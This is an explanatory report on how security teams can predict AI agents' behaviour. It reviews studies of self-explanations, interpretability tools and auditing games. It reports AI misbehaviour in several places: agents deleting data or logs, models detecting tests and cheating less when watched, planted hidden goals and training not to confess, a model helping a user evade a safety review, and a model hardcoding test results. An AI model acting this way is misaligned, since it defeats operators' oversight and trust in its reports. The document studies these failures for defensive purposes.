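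Defenders can also learn from systems other than their own. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares ways of forecasting a model's behaviour on nine tests. The average behaviour of other models was the best predictor by a wide margin, with a mean score of 0.53, compared with 0.28 for an outside analyst who had examples of the model's own past behaviour. On tests of cheating, the scores were 0.89 and 0.48. An operator with a new agent may therefore learn more from reports of what other agents did in the same situation than from a few weeks of the agent's own logs. But other models' behaviour is no help where a model differs from the rest, and on one of the nine tests it had no predictive value.

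Several other inferences are much riskier, such as predicting what a model will do from what it can explain. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) documents models that correctly answer the key questions about a concept but can't use it properly. For example, an agent that correctly explains why nobody should delete audit logs may still delete them.

Another is to go from a clean test to clean behaviour everywhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that researchers first trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The models passed the standard tests, but still occasionally gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original insecure code data. A defender who tests a coding assistant only with general questions could miss this. (A later section covers models that behave differently because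 they appear to recognise a test.)

Operators can also learn more from one failure than from many successes. If an agent deletes data once, they know it can do so with the access it has, a possibility that 200 clean runs would not have ruled out. The participants in the first study were therefore right, at least in principle, to pay more attention to wrong answers. Even a harmless failure is a reason to ask what the same behaviour could do with more access.

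Observations of a system's behavior are most useful when the operator knows what caused that behavior. An analyst who knew that the Companion hesitated over tunnel alerts because it lacked local information could expect it to hesitate over any alert that depends on local habits, including kinds the analyst had never seen.

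## Whether a model's own explanations help people predict it

Operators can also ask a model why it did something. PocketOS's founder did so after the deletion, and the agent's "confession" was weak evidence of the real cause. But an explanation that may be wrong about the cause might still help someone predict what the model will do next. Researchers can measure this by having an observer predict a model's answers with and without its explanation and counting the correct predictions.

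### Two kinds of prediction test

In forward simulation, the observer sees a new input and predicts the model's output. For example, the observer might read a request the patching agent has never received and predict what the agent will do. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input. The observer might see that the agent refused an unknown user's request to delete the firewall logs, then predict whether it would still refuse if the IT manager made the request.

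Later studies build on the design of *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), in which 32 students predicted the outputs of small neural networks. The networks judged whether film reviews were positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students studied examples without explanations and made predictions, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. The explanations never covered the test cases, so they couldn't give the answers away. Students had to answer every question, and they couldn't do well just by working out the correct answer themselves, because the networks were often wrong.

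These explanations were summaries computed by algorithms, such as lists of the most influential words. Of the five methods, one raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data, and another by 9.5 points on changed inputs. The other three had no clear effect, but with margins of error around 10 points, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped.

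### Measuring the gain

The basic measure is the simulatability gain:

gain = A₁ − A₀

where A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. An observer who is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

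A value of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means they misled the observer.

In the study, AI predictors correctly predicted 74.00% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers without its explanations and 81.38% with them, a gain of 7.38 points. Per 1,000 predictions, the explanations cut errors from 260 to 186, a normalised gain of about 28% (7.38/26). This is a net figure, because some explanations also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

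### What people gained

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues applied the counterfactual test to explanations that language models write themselves. When they asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, it answered yes and explained that, for religious reasons, people in Morocco seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't. On yes/no questions, predictions based on such explanations were right about 80% of the time, and explanations that seemed more plausible didn't lead to better predictions. The study didn't test predictions made without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations helped.

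*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares people's predictions with and without the model's explanations. The 28 student volunteers first saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They then did the task with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer also shown. Language models generated some of the follow-ups, and others changed the original question in a specific way.

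| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key word with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

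With 100 questions of each kind, the overall gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which may well be chance. People also always saw the explanations in the second round, so they may have improved partly through practice.

When the follow-up reversed an assumption, participants did worse than chance even with the explanation. One starter question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 said no, because Oscars have a different shape, weight and purpose, and the game would damage them. The follow-up was about Oscars modified to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. The explanation doesn't settle this, because the modification removes some of GPT-4's reasons but not others. Participants did best when the explanation gave a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up.

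Their confidence rose much more than their accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This could make forecasts worse. Suppose an operator is right 61.4% of the time and always claims to be 70% sure. The operator's Brier score is 0.244. With explanations, the operator is right 63.4% of the time but now claims to be 90% sure. The score rises to 0.303, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. (The participants didn't give probabilities, so their own scores are unknown.)

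### AI judges in place of people

Because human studies are slow and expensive, researchers often use language models as observers. Hong and Roth gave the task to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points on average for GPT-3.5 Turbo and by about 15 for GPT-4.1, which could already predict more of the answers without them.

The AI judges' gains aren't comparable with the 2-point gain for people, because the judges could decline to guess and the scoring counted this as an error. In one set of questions, the weaker judge guessed 44% of the time without explanations and 77% with them. Its score rose from 36% to 66%, but its accuracy when it did guess rose only from 81% to 85%. If a coin toss had decided the questions it declined, it would have scored about 64% without explanations and 77% with them, a gain of about 14 points instead of 30.

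Human and AI judges also found different questions hard. People gained most on questions that added facts, but in one comparison GPT-4.1 gained only 1 point on those questions and 23 points on questions that changed a quantity. People and an AI judge agreed only about 60% of the time when they answered the same questions.

Mayne and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. A model read a short profile, for example of a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might resign, and gave a yes/no verdict and an explanation. Five AI predictors then guessed its verdict on a similar profile that usually differed in one or two details. All 18 models' explanations improved the guesses, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. For the best ones, the normalised gain was over a third.

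This is good evidence that self-explanations can help an AI predictor, but the benefit varies by predictor. Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the five, gained 11.9 points, while Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, gained 4.8. All five also tended to predict that a verdict would change when it did not. When the verdict stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without explanations and 20% with them. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting this bias, which people may not share.

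The normalised gain also varied widely by topic. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had a car continue straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. For each model reported, between 5% and 15% of explanations left all five predictors wrong.

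### When the predictor doesn't need the explanation

An AI predictor can also do well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the labels that other models gave to texts, such as the profession of the person in a short biography. The labelling model had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Yet one predictor scored above 70% on several datasets with only a description of the task and the class names. It must therefore have matched at least 40% of the labelling model's errors on those datasets.

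Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly. When the researchers hid the class names to make the predictors rely on the explanations, an "explanation" that merely revealed the hidden names scored better than every real method, although it contained nothing about how the labelling model worked.

High accuracy with an explanation does not prove that the predictor used it. Comparing accuracy with and without the explanation largely solves this problem, because a shortcut that works in both conditions doesn't affect the difference between them. Shortcuts alone therefore probably don't account for the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured. But a small gain can mean either that the explanation contained little information or that the predictor ignored it, and a large gain may arise because the explanation helped the predictor with the task itself.

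Poché and colleagues tested explanations of text classifiers, not chatbots' explanations of their own answers. Their predictors were fairly small models that didn't reason before answering, and stronger ones might use explanations better. But a human analyst is less likely than another language model to share the predicted model's mistakes, so an AI predictor's accuracy is a poor estimate of a person's, with or without explanations.

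### Faithful or useful

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model reached its output, and useful for prediction if it helps someone foresee other outputs. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's weights is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict an answer.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same verdict. The other model had no part in the original decision, so its explanation couldn't be an account of how that decision was made. The borrowed explanations still provided roughly nine-tenths of the normalised gain that the models' own explanations did. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 31.7% with borrowed explanations and 35.9% with the models' own.

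The researchers see the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. That may be right, but most of the benefit evidently came from sensible reasoning about the case, which another capable model could supply. The researchers also define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model. By that definition, the borrowed explanations would count as mostly faithful too, so it seems better to separate whether an explanation is faithful from whether it helps people predict the model.

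*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a later experiment, supports the same conclusion. Models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and an AI judge predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while seeing a justification written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. But much of the benefit remained when the judge saw a different model's reasoning. Llama's reasoning raised the share by 24 points when the judge was predicting Llama and by 18 on average when it was predicting the other models.

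Explanations that reflect what a capable model would normally do should help operators least when a model does something abnormal, and there is limited evidence for this. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched mostly real user conversations for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". In models that write out their reasoning before answering, the researchers found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from that reasoning.

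Some of their cases resemble incidents a security team might face. One model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review because of a line in its instructions to be "direct, honest, and bold". Another invented a file name for a tool because its instructions ruled out any other text. Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing.

Training can improve self-explanations, but so far mainly in narrow settings. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that let another model predict their answers to changed questions. When the change removed a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, the prediction score rose by 35 points. With more general changes, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

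Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. But operators can only ask about edits they have already thought of, while a good explanation could reveal a cause nobody had suspected.

### From short questions to an agent's log

Most of these tests have two possible answers, both fairly common. A defender reading an agent's log during an incident has to predict an action that may be rare, and accuracy is then a bad measure. Hase and Potts use the G-mean when one outcome is much more common than the other:

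G = √(share of events predicted × share of non-events predicted)

Suppose the patching agent handles 1,000 requests and deletes the firewall logs in 10 of them. Without the agent's explanations, an analyst always predicts that the agent will keep the logs. With the explanations, the analyst predicts a deletion 58 times and is right 8 times.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
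| Deletions predicted | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| False warnings | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 94.8% |
| G-mean | 0 | 0.87 |

The explanations let the team stop eight of the ten deletions, but they also lead to 50 false warnings. The simulatability gain is therefore −4.2 points, or −420% when normalised, as if the explanations had badly misled the analyst. Similarly, positive gains on balanced questions don't show that explanations help people predict a rare action.

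A log is also much longer than the explanations in these studies. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' short explanations, averaging about 135 words, helped predictors more than the full reasoning, which averaged 722. In Hong and Roth's experiment with Wikipedia passages, step-by-step reasoning worked better, so the best format seems to depend on the task. An agent that has worked for hours may leave a log of many thousands of words, and nobody in these studies had to find the relevant line under time pressure.

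The situation that leads to an incident may also differ from earlier ones in many ways at once. In the tests with profiles, the normalised gain shrank as the researchers allowed more details to change. If prompt injection causes the incident, the attacker's text is in the agent's context when the agent writes its explanation, and may distort the explanation too. None of these experiments tested prompt injection.

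A defender can still use an explanation as a hypothesis. If the agent wrote that it deleted the logs because the request came with a legitimate patch, it should not delete them when the same request comes without the patch. The team can check this on a test system, although a rare action may not show up in a few runs. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses per prompt, which is plenty to detect a mistake that occurs in most responses but far too few to reliably detect one that occurs in 1% of them.

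## Whether interpretability tools help predict behaviour

An agent may behave differently in deployment than it does when a team tries a changed request on a test system, especially if it can tell the two apart. This is the best argument for studying a model's internals. A tool that reads activations might show that a model has recognised a test, even if its output never mentions it.

Models now recognise many tests but seldom say so. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy institute IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests by the UK AI Security Institute 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic has since used interpretability tools to look for such awareness in newer models. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos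 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

A model's behaviour is harder to predict once it suspects a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative experiment that put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to how often the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated.

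OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a gap in the other direction. It compared how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its performance, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Operators therefore can't correct for the gap by assuming that a model behaves better when it suspects a test.

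### What the tools report

A model's activations are a long list of numbers for each token. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so researchers have built tools that turn them into words.

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features, which are patterns that recur across many texts. It approximates the activation a as a sum:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is the pattern for one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. There may be tens of thousands of features, but nearly all the f's are zero for any one token, so an investigator only has to look at the few features that are active. Another language model labels each feature based on texts in which that feature is active.

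An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of the activation at each token the investigator selects, without needing a question.

Suppose an investigator uses all three on the patching agent as it reads a request to clean up the firewall logs. The readings might look like this (they are invented):

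| Tool | Possible reading at the word "logs" |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | "deleting files" (strong), "system administration" (medium), "audit trails" (weak) |
| Activation oracle, asked whether the agent finds the request unusual | "Yes, it seems unrelated to the patch" |
| Natural-language autoencoder | "A request to tidy up log files after installing an update" |

These readings describe what the agent represents at that point in the text. An investigator has to infer whether the agent would still delete the logs if the request came from someone else.

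### A coding error and its cause

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such readings help with questions of this kind. They had reason to hope so, since Karvonen had worked on activation oracles and all three co-authors on natural-language autoencoders. To get questions with known answers, they built an automated system called CHIVE, which works as follows:

1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
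2. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
3. The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs now. It tries 10 to 15 edits, some of them to rule out other explanations.
4. A judge model checks how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

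The coding error from the previous section shows what this produces. A user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, evidently because of the misleading parameter names.

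The investigator tried renaming the parameters and several other edits, and some of the results are hard to guess:

| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the error | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) | |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) | −83 |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% | −67 |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | −43 |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% | −30 |
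| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% | −13 |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | +7 |

Many programmers would probably expect the explanatory comment to fix the error, but it barely helped.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. They left out results in between because, with only 30 answers, chance could easily push a borderline result across the 30-point line. By these thresholds, the claims about "a" and "b" and about "range" and "offset" are true, those about the comment and the isolated function are false, and the other two edits are left out. Even the false claims had some plausibility, since the investigator thought each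 one worth testing.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this once with the conversation alone and once with each tool, which it could call up to five times per claim. The Gemma test had 1,294 claims, about half of them true. The researchers repeated the test with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

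Each score below is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
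| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, including when it wrote out its reasoning first. The tools still didn't help when the researchers varied the number of tool calls, tried to improve the instructions themselves, or had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising prompts and settings for each tool.

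Opus did take the readings into account. With the natural-language autoencoder, it changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards "this edit won't matter". Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. Overall accuracy fell by about two points, but the effect could be worse for a security team because the tool made Opus miss more of the edits that mattered.

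### Why the readings didn't help

Karvonen and colleagues looked most closely at the natural-language autoencoder, whose output is the easiest to read. Its readings usually described both the feature of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected the two. A statement that the feature caused the behaviour appeared in the readings for only three of 479 true claims. On the phaser panel, the useful knowledge was what was connected to what, and these readings rarely provided it.

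At least one reading gave a weaker hint of the supposed connection for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false claims. Most of these hints repeated information the predictor already had from the conversation, and adding them to its estimates improved the score by only 0.001.

The tool helped in some cases and hurt in others. In one case where it helped, a user asked Gemma for a small model to build a chatbot with, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. Opus had to predict whether Gemma would recommend a different model if the prompt mentioned that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. Without the tool, Opus put the chance at 50%. The tool's readings contained nothing about the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so Opus lowered its estimate to 25%. The lower estimate was closer, because Gemma still recommended MiniLM.

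In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch but didn't name a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", a famous streamer's name that also appeared in the prompt as another tool's default setting. The readings at that word were about famous streamers, so Opus concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter and lowered its estimate from 56% to 32%. But Gemma had copied the default, and the behaviour disappeared when the investigator changed it. An operator could have the same problem with an agent that takes a file path or an account name from the wrong part of its context.

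The researchers offer several possible explanations. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case a tool would have to analyse the model's weights or the computation itself. Or the information may be there, but current tools fail to extract it. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Games in which the tools helped

The researchers found the result surprising because similar tools had helped in auditing games. In these games, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Samuel Marks, who supervised the CHIVE study, had run one with colleagues in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in that game discovered the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it.

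That count doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. A technique introduced in the same game needs no access to activations. The auditor makes the model write the user's next message and looks for clues to the model's training. Human auditors also can't repeat a game once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and trained 56 models for it to audit. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using one of two methods. The agent questioned a model at length and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right.

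With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools didn't look inside the model:

| Technique | Agent writes the prompts | A second model writes many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Have the model continue raw text, outside any chat | About 35% | 58.0% |
| Have it write the user's next message | About 35% | 53.2% |
| Choose the first words of its answer | About 35% | 51.6% |

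The techniques did not help until another model applied them widely. In two-thirds of the audits where the raw-text technique was available, the agent never used it on its own.

Tools that read or alter activations helped the agent with some models. They raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents and had received the weaker training against confessing. With sparse autoencoders, the agent discovered one such model's scepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 without them. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two other techniques in the table. On models with the stronger training, tools that read or alter activations made the agent slightly worse on average.

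The agent also failed to use good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

### Three medical biases

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) suggests that a tool's value depends on the behaviour an auditor is looking for. The researchers planted one of three biases in each of 163 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that answer medical questions. The models recommended lower doses for Asian patients, diagnosed women with rheumatoid arthritis too readily, or chose aggressive treatment for young patients. An AI auditor tried to identify the bias, and a judge scored its description from 1 to 5.

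All three tools in the study helped the auditor find the racial bias. Besides sparse autoencoders, the study used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words, and honesty steering, which changes activations in a direction associated with honest answers. In one audit, the Jacobian lens produced "Asians" and "ethnicity" alongside "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller". The model's average score rose from 3.44 to 4.44 with the Jacobian lens.

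But race was also the easiest of the biases to find without any tool. When models gave a biased answer about dosage, their written reasoning used the patient's race 79% of the time. Models with the age bias mentioned age in only 9% of such cases. An auditor therefore needed the most help with age, but honesty steering lowered the average score for age by 0.21. In one case, the steered model mentioned lithium, a drug that did not appear in the patient's description. The auditor took this for a bias towards lithium and spent the whole audit on it without testing age.

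The Jacobian lens's results also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The lens revealed more of the race bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that had remained better at ordinary conversation. A tool's success on one planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another, let alone on behaviour that nobody planted.

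### Predicting decisions from planted rules

Unlike these games, CHIVE used behaviours that nobody had planted, and its task was to predict the effect of an edit instead of finding a tendency. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) combined planted behaviour with a prediction task, which helps to separate the effects of these two differences.

Researchers trained 720 small models to make yes/no decisions from ten facts. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car based on facts such as its price and horsepower. Each model followed a hidden rule that depended on one to four of the facts. An AI predictor saw ten decisions, worked out a rule, and applied it to 90 new cases. Some models had learned to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none.

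| What the predictor had besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Correct explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| What the model wrote when asked to explain | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Neither sparse autoencoders nor circuit tracing, which tries to map the steps of the computation, gave a reliable gain here, even though the behaviour was planted. So the natural behaviours in CHIVE can't be the only reason prediction was difficult.

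Relevance patching did improve predictions, by about 4 to 6 points. It works backwards from a decision to calculate how much each fact contributed, which is close to measuring how the decision would change if the fact were different. Zhong and colleagues found that its scores mostly reflected whether a fact was part of the hidden rule. The logit lens, another tool that turns activations into words, mostly reflected which fact the model was processing, whether or not it mattered. The advantage of relevance patching grew to about 10 points when the predictor had only three decisions to learn from. Among models that gave no explanation, the advantage was about 6.5 points for rules that depended on two or three facts and 3.6 points for rules with four.

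Karvonen and colleagues didn't test a tool of this kind, so their result applies only to tools that describe activations. But a decision based on ten labelled facts is much simpler than an agent's choice of action after reading several long documents. The small models in *Pando* may also have been poorly suited to the test. Wang and colleagues found that the original training had damaged the models' general abilities. When they retrained 80 models more gently, the logit lens tended to improve most in those whose abilities recovered most.

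### Finding a tendency and predicting a response

An interpretability tool that helps an auditor find out whether a model has some undesirable tendency can still be useless for predicting what the model will do with a particular input, which is what an operator needs to know to anticipate an incident.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder lists 50 features that are active while the patching agent works, and one of them is labelled "removing traces of activity". An auditor can turn each label into a question for the agent and discard the 49 that reveal nothing. One good hint among 50 is then quite useful, since each wrong one takes only a little time to check. In its better audits, the auditing agent in *AuditBench* succeeded this way, by taking a hint from the tool and testing it in conversation.

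Suppose an operator has to predict whether the agent will delete the logs if the request comes from the IT manager instead of a contractor. The same label may be active for both senders just because their requests mention deleting logs. It would help the operator only if it showed how the agent's decision depends on the sender.

A correct description of a tendency may not be enough to predict when it will appear. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. An auditor who discovered that the model was sometimes too positive, but not towards whom, would still predict many of its answers wrongly.

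Planted behaviours may also be easier for these tools to detect. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model trained to keep a word secret. Auditors can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation, and that concept is often the secret word. But the cause of the error with randomNum was in the prompt, along with the rest of the script, so it did not stand out.

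### AI predictors and read-only tools

All the predictors in the CHIVE study were AI models, and people might use the readings differently. In the tests of self-explanations, weaker AI predictors tended to gain more than stronger ones, so an analyst who is worse than Opus at predicting from the conversation alone might benefit. But the sparse autoencoder could return up to 480 labels per call (15 features for each of 32 tokens), and an analyst with a queue of alerts would have little time to read them. A test with analysts would be worthwhile, but the AI results give no particular reason to expect a large gain.

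The researchers also let the predictors read activations but not change them. Methods that change activations during a run to see how the output changes are better suited to finding causes. Excluding these methods was reasonable in this experiment, because a predictor that could intervene in the model could come close to running the edit itself instead of predicting its effect. But it means the study doesn't measure what an interpretability team with full access to a model could find out. It is also unclear how high a perfect tool could have scored, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

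### Running the edit instead

Karvonen and colleagues concede that predicting these results has no practical use in itself, because anyone who can use the model can make the edit and count the answers. A full investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the AI investigator and judge. With 30 answers before the edit and 30 after, chance will rarely move the rate by more than about 25 points, so a real effect of 50 points is hard to miss. By comparison, Opus was wrong about roughly a quarter of the claims, with or without tools.

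Running the edit can also expose a wrong explanation. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

Many security teams can only study a model by testing its behaviour. A company that uses a vendor's model over the internet usually can't read its activations, but it can send the same request 30 times from the IT manager's account and 30 times from a contractor's, and compare the responses.

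The team still has to think of the right edit. A tool might help, but there is little evidence of that so far. The researchers took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of odd behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, each model named the cause within its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Tools may be more useful for scanning many transcripts for behaviour nobody has noticed yet, but the researchers didn't test this. They also left out behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of answers, which would include many security incidents.

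Running an edit is least informative when the model behaves differently because it suspects a test, since the run is itself a test. Looking inside the model would be most valuable in this situation, but a tool's output is also hardest to check here. Anthropic's 43% figure depends on a judge model classifying the readings as connecting awareness of a test with a particular choice. That connection is a causal claim, and in the CHIVE study, readings from the natural-language autoencoder almost never included one. cheema also objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

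Adding a line to the prompt, as peralice did, measures the effect of telling a model about a test. It doesn't show what the model does when it becomes suspicious on its own, or what it would have done without any suspicion. Developers need to observe real use to learn that. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and deployment alongside standard tests and adversarial audits, and Hsu and Arnesen found their gap by comparing tests with real use.

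A security team can make the same comparison without access to the model's internals, by checking whether its agent respects restrictions as often in the live logs as on the test system. However, this works only for situations that have already come up in live use, so the team could discover that the patching agent deletes real firewall logs only after it has done so.

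## Training people to expect surprises

A security team can't try every situation on a test system, so its members will see some of an agent's behaviour for the first time in live use. Airlines can't rehearse every emergency either. In a Dutch simulator experiment published in 2018, pilots whose training had been varied and unpredictable coped much better with an emergency they had never seen.

### Half an hour in an unfamiliar aircraft

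Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, a type most of them hardly knew. Each did 14 practice runs with three kinds of fault: an engine failure during take-off, an engine failure in flight and a rudder failure.

The researchers told ten pilots in advance what would fail and how to respond, and had them practise each kind of fault several times before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would fail, and learned what it was after their first attempt. They faced the faults in mixed order, and the timing, the wind and which engine failed varied much more.

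Both groups could learn the same principle. When one engine fails, the other makes the aircraft turn and roll. Pilots can counteract this with the rudder and the control surfaces on the wings, but below about 80 knots these are too weak. Adding power on the working engine at that speed makes the turn and roll worse.

In the main test, the right engine fell to 40% power during take-off, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both faults, but never together, and they had to work out for themselves how to land. They also faced a fault unrelated to their practice, in which the airspeed indicator read further and further below the true speed.

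| Result | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Throttle on the working engine at 80 knots | 56% | 19% |
| Time to name the engine failure | 20.5 s | 22.0 s |
| Time to name the airspeed fault | 136 s | 118 s |

The difference in landings is large even for such small groups. Three pilots from the predictable group added power when they lost control, contrary to the principle. But the varied group was no quicker to name the engine failure, and its lead on the airspeed fault may be due to chance. Varied practice therefore seems to have taught the pilots to apply a principle to a new combination of faults. There is little sign that it made them better at noticing surprises in general, although ten pilots per group are too few to rule out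 a modest benefit.

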